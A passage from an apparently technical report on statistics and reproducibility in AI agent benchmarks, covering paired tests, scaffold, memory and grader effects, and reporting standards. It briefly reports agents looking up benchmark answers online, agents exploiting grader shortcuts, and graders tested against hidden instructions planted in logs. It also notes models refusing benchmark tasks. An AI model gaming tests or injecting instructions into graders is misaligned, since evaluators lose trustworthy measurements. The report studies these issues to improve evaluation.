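This is below the 5% threshold. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives a common approximation that compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-squared distribution, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of tasks each agent won. Here the approximation gives a p-value of about 0.011, roughly half the exact one, so the exact test is safer when the agents disagree on few tasks.

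The same two success rates can lead to a different conclusion. If A alone had solved 14 tasks, B alone six, and both agents another 15, the scores would still be 58% and 42%, but $p$ would be 0.115, too high to rule out chance.

McNemar's test also limits the smallest gap a small benchmark can detect. If one agent wins every disagreement, five disagreements give a $p$ of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so six is the smallest number that passes the threshold. On $M$ tasks, the gap must therefore be at least $6/M$, or 30 percentage points on 20 tasks and 8 points on 75. On PaperBenchX, GPT-6-Astra fully reproduced one paper more than Fable 5.1, two more than Fable 5 and four more than GPT-5.6-sol. None of those leads could pass the test, whichever papers each agent reproduced.

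*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) applied the exact test to public leaderboard results, correcting for multiple comparisons. On CORE-Bench's 45 code-rerunning tasks, the test could not distinguish 67.5% of agent pairs. In a simulation based on the observed disagreements, a true gap had to be about 25 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. On 65 scientific programming tasks from SciCode, the test could not distinguish any pair, and the highest and lowest scores differed by only 9.2 points.

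A result that is not significant does not show that two agents are equally good. Using 90% intervals, Srinivasan and Menzies could place the difference within 10 points for only 2.1% of agent pairs on CORE-Bench. The other pairs might differ by more. On SciCode they could do so for 75.7% of pairs, so most pairs probably do perform similarly on that benchmark.

Evidence can also fall close to the threshold for statistical significance. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the same model on 169 general software tasks with two configurations of one scaffold. The new configuration shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent was stuck. With little room in the model's context, 34 tasks succeeded only under the new configuration and five only under the old one, which is strong evidence of an improvement. With about twice as much room, 20 tasks succeeded only under the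 new configuration and nine only under the old one. The $p$-value was 0.061, yet the 95% bootstrap interval for the improvement ran from 0.6 to 13.0 points, which excludes zero. The interval is more informative here than "significant" or "not significant" because it shows that the benefit could be negligible or substantial.

### Repeating runs in a paired comparison

If each task has several runs, an evaluator can average them for each agent before taking the difference. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, averaged three runs per task and used the tasks as the units of analysis. With $N$ runs per task, the variance of the difference is

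$$\frac{\omega^2+q_A/N+q_B/N}{M}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the agents' average variances within a task. The new term, $\omega^2$, is the variance between tasks of the difference in the agents' true chances of success. It is small if the agents find the same tasks hard. Pairing removes much of the effect of task difficulty but none of the random variation between runs.

The next table applies this to 75 tasks, using the earlier example's variances of 0.147 between tasks and 0.093 within them. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two agents' true chances of success.

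| Runs per task | Gap detectable with 80% power, unpaired (points) | Gap detectable with 80% power, paired (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | 11 |
| 10 | 18 | 9 |

Repeated runs substantially improve a paired comparison but barely help an unpaired one. Wang found that once the comparison is paired, variation within questions usually exceeds variation between them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points to pass the 5% significance threshold in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

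If new tasks are available at no extra cost, adding them is still slightly better than repeating runs. In the example, running 225 tasks once would reduce the smallest detectable gap to about 9 points, compared with 11 for running 75 tasks three times.

On ARE-bench, GPT-6.1-Sol leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 9.3 points on strict success, with 75 tasks and three runs of each. By these illustrative figures, the benchmark would often miss a true gap of that size even if the agents were compared task by task. We would need the results for each task, not just the two overall scores, to judge how strong the evidence for the lead is.

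### Best-of-k results and single runs

Some evaluations run an agent several times and report only its best result. Comparing that result with another agent's single run is misleading, because the best of several runs is usually higher even if the agents are identical. For example, DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 on SWE-bench Verified was 18.5 points higher than its pass@1 with the R2E-Gym scaffold.

Comparing one model's best of several runs with another's single run can also hide a real difference between the models. In the flight-delay study, the median AUC from a single run was 0.7385 with GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.7482 with the larger GLM-5.3. The smaller model's best of three runs had a median of 0.7473, which nearly closes the gap. Its best of five had a median above the larger model's single-run 0.7482 in every scaffold. When both models had three runs, the larger one was again ahead, by 0.0091.

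Picking the highest-scoring candidate tends to overstate how good it is, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 sets of written instructions for an agent and estimated the success rate of the best set for each of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. The average rose from 49.2% with one candidate to 61.8% with 100. They calculated that it would have been only about 3.4 points lower if all 100 candidates had been equally good, so most of the 12.6-point improvement came from picking the luckiest scores.

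A fair comparison gives both agents the same number of attempts and the same method of choosing among those attempts. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that writes new instructions for itself after a failed attempt and then tries again. On Terminal-Bench, the system scored 2.3 points higher than the same agent retrying under an equal budget without new instructions, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. If the baseline had been a single attempt, the measured advantage would also have included any gain from retrying alone.

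## Would another team get the same score?

Two evaluations of an agent rarely produce the same score, even with identical setups. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on general software tasks, which means two single runs could differ by about 4 points by chance ($1.96\times1.5\times\sqrt{2}\approx4.2$). A second team may also unknowingly use a different scaffold, smaller machines or a stricter grader. These can make the difference much larger, and repeating the runs will not remove it.

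### How one model went from 42% to 95%

The clearest example in research code comes from CORE-Bench. On its hardest level, an agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the software, runs it and answers questions about the results. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, explained in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* how a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, had gone from a score of 42% to 95% in about a week.

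Two-thirds of the rise came from the scaffold. Kapoor's team had used CORE-Agent, a scaffold they wrote to test many models in the same way. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead, and it scored 78%. Changing the scaffold had a quite different effect on other models.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
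| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |

*CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists a single run on 45 tasks for each of these results. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's exact test gives p ≤ 0.011, regardless of which tasks both runs solved). Opus 4.1 solved four fewer with Claude Code, which is too small a difference to be significant on the same test. Kapoor was unsure why the effect varied so much. The newer models may be tuned to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Because the effect depends on the model, a team can't correct for a change of scaffold by adding a fixed number of points.

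The remaining 17 points came from the grading. Kapoor's team had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next result. For three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

$$\bar x \pm 4.30\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

If the code gives exactly the same number every time, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an agent fails if its computer rounds the last digit differently. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one.

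After checking by hand, the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The final score was 42 out of 44. (Starting from 35 out of 45, this adds up only if the removed task had counted as a success or one of the eight had already passed.)

The leaderboard shows a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5, so its 95% is not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 62%. The manual check also focused on tasks the agent had apparently failed, so it finds answers the grader wrongly rejected, but not ones it wrongly accepted.

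### Changes behind a model's name

CORE-Bench is part of a larger project, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which built one framework to run many agents under the same conditions. The project collected 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Three of the benchmarks involve scientific code, and the others cover general programming, web browsing and customer service. Earlier evaluations were rarely comparable, because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

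The project showed that one model name can refer to different versions of a model. Some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing its name or telling users. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other providers, could by default serve versions of a model stored at different levels of numerical precision under the same name. OpenAI also stopped accepting one setting for its o3 and o4-mini models, which broke several scaffolds. If a scaffold fails without an error message, the evaluator may count the result as the model's failure. Kapoor and colleagues do not separately estimate how much each of these changes affected scores.

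Default settings can also differ between providers. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left the reasoning level unset, which selected the highest level for both GLM models. A team whose provider used a different default would be testing a different agent. The team also couldn't easily predict whether its score would rise or fall, because a higher reasoning setting reduced accuracy in most of the leaderboard's comparisons.

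Scores can also differ because teams handle refusals differently. In PaperBenchX, Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the 93 tasks, and Wu and colleagues had Opus 5 attempt them instead. A team that counted those refusals as failures could get a lower score for Fable 5.1 from the same behaviour.

### Problems that only the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to help read the logs of four benchmarks. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and looked up the answers. Another team that blocked internet access would probably get a lower score.

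Kapoor and colleagues also found evaluators' mistakes in the logs. One scaffold for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had given the agent data it should not have had. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard them. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, included an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but gave no answer because it was not sure the information was sufficient, so a different wording could have changed its score.

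None of these problems would have been visible in a table of success rates, so a second team that gets a different score needs the first team's logs to find out why.

### Memory and time limits

Computing resources can change a score even when the model and scaffold stay the same. The best measurements come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which covers general coding tasks. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing set-up, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

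Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommended, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The service behind the official leaderboard allowed such spikes.

Anthropic measured the effect by testing one Claude model under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Across that range, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points ($p<0.01$).

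Fewer crashes explain only part of that rise. When Anthropic tripled the limits, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain ($p=0.40$). Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between triple limits and no limits, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that increase, so the rest must have come from approaches that more resources made possible.

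In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausts a small container's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model appears to be better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Research code may be more sensitive to memory because it often involves large datasets and simulations, but Anthropic did not test it. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups match. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure by how much.

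Time limits matter on research code. In ScienceIDE, extending the limit from 20 minutes to an hour helped one agent far more than another. Terminal-Bench now bases its time limits on initial runs with ample resources, and version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task.

Lin and colleagues list the processors, memory and time allowed for ARE-bench tasks. However, they ran the tasks that needed no GPU in two kinds of container system, and they had not yet verified the physical machines or GPU models. If the two container systems enforce memory limits differently, another team could copy every published limit and still get a different score.

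### Tasks that change after release

A benchmark can also change without changing its name. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the test did not match the instructions. One test required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. 43% of the faulty tasks depended on a package, website or online service that had changed since release, and 29% had unsuitable limits on time, memory or processors. Some tasks had more than one fault.

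Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the agents' ranking (rank correlation 0.958). A team using the repaired version could therefore find that the same agents were best but get quite different percentages.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which old results remain valid. When the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again, for example because the tasks or limits have changed. When the second changes, they only need to regrade saved results. When the third changes, the results remain valid. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Two of the removed tasks had become so easy that the latest models solved them every time, and removing such tasks lowers a model's percentage score even though the model has not changed.

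Teams may also run different parts of the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Each model's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range, depending on how many of the other 23 problems it would have solved.

### How grading errors shift a success rate

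Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs. The grader wrongly fails a share $\beta$ of the successful runs and wrongly passes a share $\alpha$ of the failed ones. The observed success rate is then

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$$

The table shows the result if $\beta$ is 10% and $\alpha$ is 5%.

| True success rate (%) | Correctly passed (%) | Wrongly passed (%) | Observed success rate (%) |
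|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 45.0 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 81.0 | 0.5 | 81.5 |

The errors raise the weakest agent's score and lower the strongest agent's, so a true gap of 80 points shrinks to 68. False passes are the bigger problem for weak agents. At a true rate of 10%, a third of the apparent successes are false. More runs make the observed rate more precise but bring it no closer to the true one. An evaluator who has estimated both error rates from a hand-checked sample can correct for them:

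$$p=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

This arithmetic helps explain why CORE-Bench's grading errors went unnoticed for so long. The grader had rejected seven or eight of Opus 4.5's 42 correct results, or nearly one in five. When the best agents scored about 20%, the same error rate would have lowered their scores by only about 4 points. Kapoor adds that stronger agents more often found valid solutions that the benchmark's creators had not expected.

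A grader's error rates can also differ between agents. Suppose two agents both have a true success rate of 40%, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of each agent's successes. If it wrongly passes 2% of the first agent's failures and 15% of the second's, the observed rates are 39.2% and 47.0%, so the second agent appears to lead by almost 8 points. The rate of wrong passes could be higher for the second agent if it finds more shortcuts that satisfy the grader.

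*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) separates flaws in scoring from flaws in the task itself. In a valid task, an agent succeeds if and only if it has the ability being tested. CORE-Bench's missing dataset violates this condition because even a capable agent must fail, as does an answer posted online, because an agent can succeed without the ability. Scoring is valid if the grader passes all successful attempts and no others. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Zhu and colleagues found that such flaws can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true success rate of 20% could appear as 40%.

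A flawed score can still be repeatable. Kapoor notes that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. Any team using that grader would have credited an agent that did nothing, so agreement between teams would not have revealed the error.

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into a checklist that also includes rules for reporting. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies this checklist to agents that try to improve published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes every score with the benchmark's standard program, so no score depends on code written by the agent under test. Another agent checks each run's record for signs of cheating, and the researchers validated its verdicts against human judgment.

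### What happens when the grader changes?

On ARE-bench, the language model GLM-5.3 grades whether an agent has met each requirement. To test how much the choice of grader matters, Lin and colleagues had two other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, grade the same work. These two graders agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are passes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail five, and disagree on ten. They agree on 90%, but since each passes 90 items, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieve:

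$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On ARE-bench, the graders would have agreed on about 74% of verdicts by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.72.

DeepSeek was consistently stricter than Qwen. In 648 of their 715 disagreements (91%), DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed. Overall, DeepSeek passed 82.1% of items and Qwen passed 88.0%.

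Such a difference can have a much larger effect on the strict success rate, because one failed item fails the whole run. DeepSeek rejected 7.5% of the items that Qwen passed. If those rejections were scattered at random, DeepSeek would pass every item in only about 30% of the runs where Qwen did ($0.925^{15.6}\approx0.30$). The real share is probably higher, because failed items tend to cluster in the same runs.

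Lin and colleagues ranked seven models by their partial scores on 20 tasks, and the ranking changed little between graders. The rank correlation between the DeepSeek and Qwen graders was 0.964, which means that one pair of adjacent models swapped places. Between the original GLM grader and DeepSeek it was 0.929, or two such swaps. GPT-6.1-Sol came first with all three graders, so another team using a different grader could expect to confirm its lead, but not its exact score of 66.2%. Lin and colleagues had no independent human verdicts for this comparison, so it cannot show which grader was right.

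### Can the agent's own result be regenerated?

Two teams can agree that an agent succeeded even if its code would not reproduce the result. PaperBenchX guards against this by rerunning each submission, a step Wu and colleagues call a clean replay.

One of the public tasks uses Meep, a program that simulates light. The agent must reproduce a paper's findings on how a layered grating reflects light, both without slots and at four slot widths. It has seven hours to write and test the simulations. It then submits its code with a script called `reproduce.sh`, which must run the entire experiment without help.

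The evaluators record the submitted files and delete all results and temporary files left by the agent's work. They start a fresh copy of the software environment, add only the submitted package and run the script. The script has no internet access and cannot reach the scoring criteria or reference results. The evaluators keep their own record of whether the script finished, how long it took and which version of the code they ran.

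They then lock the new output so that it can't change during grading. Each claim needs evidence from the replay. For example, if the agent reports that a simulation settled on a stable solution, the replay must have produced a record showing this. The grader can use the agent's report to find a file, but not as a substitute for a missing one. The agent loses credit for a missing file only on the criteria that depend on it.

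This procedure catches scripts that load cached results instead of computing them, because the cached files are gone. It also catches code that depends on a file the agent forgot to submit, or on a package it installed by hand during development. Other checks look for unfinished simulations, output copied from one experimental condition to another, and links to files outside the permitted folders.

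Wu and colleagues also test the grading system by giving it valid submissions and deliberately damaged ones. They check that each fault reduces credit only where it should. Some test cases include a report or log with hidden instructions to the grader, to check that these cannot change the score.

A clean replay can't show that the code is scientifically correct. Rerunning the PRBench code with the hard-coded decay rates, for example, would regenerate the same misleading figures. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by also requiring the simulator's logs and raw output. But their replay uses the same software environment as the original run, so a successful replay does not guarantee that the code will work in a different one.

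Outside teams cannot repeat the whole PaperBenchX evaluation or verify its overall result, because Wu and colleagues have released only 12 of the 93 tasks. They keep the other 81 private to prevent future models from training on them, which would contaminate later scores. Outside teams can still check the method on the public tasks, though three of those need commercial software.

### Exact repetition or agreement within uncertainty?

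The right standard for repeating an evaluation depends on which part of it a team wants to repeat. Exact repetition means getting identical output. Agreement within uncertainty means that two scores differ by no more than their known sources of variation would explain.

In the flight-delay study, scores varied roughly 50 times as much between an agent's runs as between repeated trainings of one finished program. It is reasonable to require a finished program to give nearly the same result when it is retrained, but not to require the agent to write the same program twice.

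Grading can often be reproduced exactly. If a team publishes its agents' outputs and its scoring program, anyone can recompute a score based on fixed tests or numerical comparisons. If a language model does the grading, the team can publish each of the model's verdicts so that others can recompute the total and check a sample by hand.

For the agent's runs, requiring scores to agree within their uncertainty is fairer than requiring exact repetition. Fresh runs are better evidence that a score is typical, because an exact repeat of a lucky run only reproduces its unusually high score. Customers of hosted models also cannot repeat runs exactly. Where exact repetition is possible, it helps developers find bugs and lets an auditor confirm that a reported run happened.

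The expected difference is easy to calculate when both teams use the same tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty to the comparison. If each team runs $M$ tasks $N$ times, and $q$ is the average variance within a task, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{NM}}$$

With 75 tasks, three runs of each and the earlier value of 0.093 for $q$, two identical set-ups would give scores within 5.6 points of each other 95% of the time. With one run per task, the range widens to 9.8 points.

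Imprecise evaluations meet this standard too easily. If each team ran every task once, an incorrect memory limit could lower one score by 6 points and the two results would still usually agree. A stricter test requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the scores to lie within a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 5 points, two identical set-ups would pass this test 80% of the time only if each team ran all 75 tasks about nine times. If the first team had run them only three times, the chance of passing would stay below 80% however many times the second team ran them.

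## What should a report of agent results contain?

A second team can check a score only if the first team recorded how it got it. Recent papers on research agents describe their tasks and graders in detail. They differ more in how often they repeat runs and how they handle runs that time out or never start.

### Present practice

The table compares ARE-bench, PaperBenchX and RECLAIM with the general software engineering benchmark in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark does not cover research code, but its statistics are the most complete of the four.

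| | ARE-bench | PaperBenchX | RECLAIM | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 75 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Runs per agent and task | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Uncertainty given with the score | Standard deviation of three overall scores | None | None | 95% intervals for tasks, for runs and for differences between models |
| Incomplete runs | Timeouts graded on the files delivered | Missing work scores zero; another model takes over refused tasks | Four runs that never started count as failures | Runs that reached a step or output limit excluded and repeated |
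| Grader | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6-sol and automatic checks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Automatic tests for over 99% of the credit |
| Released | The project files needed to repeat each task | 12 tasks with their grading materials | All tasks, code and transcripts | 24 tasks with graders and results |

PaperBenchX's 930 results come from ten agents on 93 tasks, so Wu and colleagues ran each agent once per task. Salunkhe and colleagues also ran each agent once per task, so they call their rates point estimates, interpret only large gaps, and don't rank agents with similar scores.

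ARE-bench, PRBench and SocSci-Repro-Bench each have three runs per task, but the figures after the ± signs in ARE-bench are not margins of error. None of the three research-code papers in the table gives an interval for an agent's performance on other tasks of the same kind. All three use a language model for much of the grading, and only Salunkhe and colleagues compare its grades with human grades of the same runs.

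### Five runs and three kinds of interval

For each ExpertCrowd-SWE task, an engineer who knows a software project well wrote a request to change it. The requests have a median length of 148 words, and the engineers' own solutions change a median of 471 lines. An agent earns partial credit for each requirement it meets. Failing an essential requirement caps the score, and on some tasks a serious breach, such as editing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero.

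Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows the four with the highest scores.

| Model | Score (%) | 95% margin for other tasks (points) | 95% margin for repeated runs (points) | Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | Tasks with full credit in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 36 | 15 |
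| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 9 | 1 |

The public leaderboard gives the margin for other tasks, which comes from the spread of a model's task averages. The margin for repeated runs comes from the spread of the five overall scores.

To compare two models, Vrdoljak and colleagues calculate the difference between them on each task and then resample the tasks. This can reveal a difference even when the models' separate intervals overlap, as they do for Fable 5.1 (42.8% to 50.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.7% to 44.3%). The paired interval for their difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so Fable 5.1 is very probably better on tasks like these. For Opus 5.5 and Astra, the paired interval runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points. Because that interval includes zero, the benchmark results don't establish which model is better.

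The last two columns are more useful to someone choosing between Opus 5.5 and Astra. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than Astra did, so it suits a user who can run several attempts and check them. Astra suits a user who has only one attempt and needs it to be right, because there were more tasks on which it earned full credit every time.

The report still has weak points. Fable 5.1 has the narrowest margin for repeated runs, although its results on individual tasks varied the most of any model, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that this variation averages out across tasks. It does, but not to that extent. If runs are independent, 500 runs with that much variation give a margin of at least

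$$1.96\times\frac{16.9}{\sqrt{500}}\approx1.5\text{ points}$$

The published ±0.4 is probably low by chance, because an estimate from only five overall scores is very imprecise. The wider intervals treat the 100 tasks as independent, although only 17 engineers wrote them.

The treatment of limits matters more. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded runs that reached 1,000 steps or the output limit and repeated them until they had five valid runs per task. This affected 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, but none by Astra. Suppose those 27 runs had counted as zeros among Opus 5.5's 500, in place of runs with an average score. Its result would be

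$$67.3\times\frac{473}{500}\approx63.7\%$$

which is exactly Astra's score. This is close to a worst case, since a run that reaches a limit may have earned partial credit, and the tasks involved were probably harder than average. But a decision about 27 runs could account for the whole gap between the two leading models. Readers can work this out only because Vrdoljak and colleagues published the number of exclusions for each model.

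### What the published guidance recommends

Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In January 2026, the agency published voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing the result for each task alongside the total, qualify their claims, and count both the choice of tasks and the randomness of the model as sources of variation. The draft also lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

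The Princeton researchers support all of this but disagree with the draft about repeated runs. The draft treats the number of runs per task as a choice that depends on weighing cost against uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show how consistent an agent is.

A report could omit repeated runs of the same task if it makes no claims about consistency. One run on each of many tasks gives the most precise average, so always requiring repeated runs could waste money.

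In a second NIST document, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state whether a score describes the benchmark's own questions or similar questions in general. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, so if a report doesn't name the measure, readers can't tell whether a "significant" difference applies beyond the benchmark's own questions.

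The same document recommends a family of methods called generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ succeeds on task $i$ depends on the model's ability $a_m$ and the task's difficulty $b_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=a_m-b_i$$

A model with an ability of 1 would succeed 73% of the time on a task of difficulty 0, and 27% of the time on a task of difficulty 2. Results from many models help estimate how hard each task is, which makes the estimate for any single model more precise. NIST tested the approach with 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks and got narrower intervals than with simple averages. Unusual difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty questions.

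The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that the same tasks are hard for all AI models, which ExpertCrowd-SWE gives reason to doubt. Its task scores for Opus 5.5 and Astra had a correlation of only 0.42, and the two models were at least 40 points apart on 14 of the 100 tasks. Such an assumption is also hard to check with a few dozen research tasks and a handful of agents. NIST says that these statistical models rely on more assumptions than simple averages, so a report that uses one should also give the simple average and its interval.

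Miller's simpler advice is to put an error bar on every score and compare models question by question. Bowyer and colleagues disagree mainly about which intervals to use on small benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for tasks and grading should come first, because a precise interval around a badly graded score is of little use.

Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, produced *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of language models and refers readers to other sources, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist, for evaluating agents. Many of its practices also apply to agents. It recommends that evaluators balance statistical power against their budget when choosing the number of tasks and runs, record every change to the procedure, and compare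 an automatic grader with human judgment on a representative sample.

It also suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private so that developers cannot train models on them. That conflicts with releasing transcripts, because a full transcript reveals the task. As a compromise, PaperBenchX and ExpertCrowd-SWE release a small part of their tasks. RECLAIM releases everything, and Salunkhe and colleagues plan to rely on new tasks instead of secrecy, since their method can build another set from each year's conference papers. Full release allows much better checking but works only if someone keeps paying for new tasks.

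### A reporting list

The following list combines these recommendations with problems that evaluators have met in practice.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and scaffold, the prompt and the reasoning level | Each of them can change the score |
| How the developers found, selected and rejected tasks | Readers need this to judge which other work the score applies to |
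| Number of tasks, number of separate sources, and runs per task | These determine how precise the score can be |
| The rule for success, with both the strict rate and the partial score | An agent can do most of the work and rarely finish |
| The count and the denominator for every stage | A percentage alone hides how many tasks are behind it and which runs it leaves out |
| Limits on time, memory, computing and internet access | Some failures come from the limits |
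| Timeouts, crashes, refusals and excluded runs, counted for each agent | The rule for handling them can change the ranking |
| The grader, its version, and its error rates on a hand-checked sample | More runs do not correct a biased grader |
| An interval, with a statement of what it covers | An interval for the same tasks can be much narrower than one for similar tasks |
| Paired differences, and the smallest difference the design can detect | Without them, readers may take a lucky lead for a real one, or a missed difference for equality |
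| The number of attempts, and how the evaluators chose among them | The best of several attempts beats a single one even if the agents are identical |
| The outcome of every run at every task | Other researchers can then calculate whatever the report left out |
| Logs, submitted code, and the result of a clean replay | These reveal shortcuts and mistakes that a score conceals |

Most of these items fit in a sentence or a small table. The logs and the outcome of every run belong in a data file, and evaluators already have both.

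### Denominators, timeouts and refusals

A stage's success rate depends on which runs it includes. In PaperBenchX, 8.6% of all attempts were full reproductions, compared with 17.4% of those that had done well on modelling and execution. The 8.6% measures how often an agent finishes, but readers need both figures to find the stage where attempts fail.

Lin and colleagues give the number of ARE-bench tasks behind each stage, so readers can see that one task accounts for 5 points in data and environment but 2.4 in design. They also leave out checklist items that did not apply in a run, such as a requirement that holds only if the agent changes a certain file. This is fair to the agent, but the number of items can then differ between two runs of the same task, so the published results should include that number.

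ARE-bench grades a run that reaches its time limit on the files delivered by then, whereas ExpertCrowd-SWE, by Vrdoljak and colleagues, repeats runs that hit a limit. The first rule suits a researcher with a deadline, who would have only those files to work with. The second is more appropriate for measuring what the agent can do when nothing stops it. A report can serve both purposes by giving the score under each rule. If the evaluators can't produce both scores, reporting the number of affected runs at least lets readers work out how far apart the scores could be.

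Refusals cause a similar problem. Fable 5.1 refused 11 of PaperBenchX's 93 tasks and Fable 5 refused 13. Opus 5's work determined the scores on those tasks, so the published results for the two Fable models partly measure Opus 5.

The next table gives estimated partial scores under three rules. The estimates assume that Opus 5 scored 52.5%, its overall average, on the refused tasks, and they would change if those tasks were easier or harder than the rest.

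| Rule for refused tasks | Fable 5.1 (%) | Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count Opus 5's work, as published | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Count as zero | about 52 | about 51 |
| Leave out | about 59 | about 59 |

Under the published rule, Fable 5.1 ranks second, just behind GPT-6-Astra. If refusals counted as zero, Fable 5.1 would be roughly level with Opus 5 and behind GPT-5.6-sol, which scored 55.1%. If the refused tasks were left out, it would be about level with GPT-6-Astra, but the two models would then be scored on different sets of tasks.

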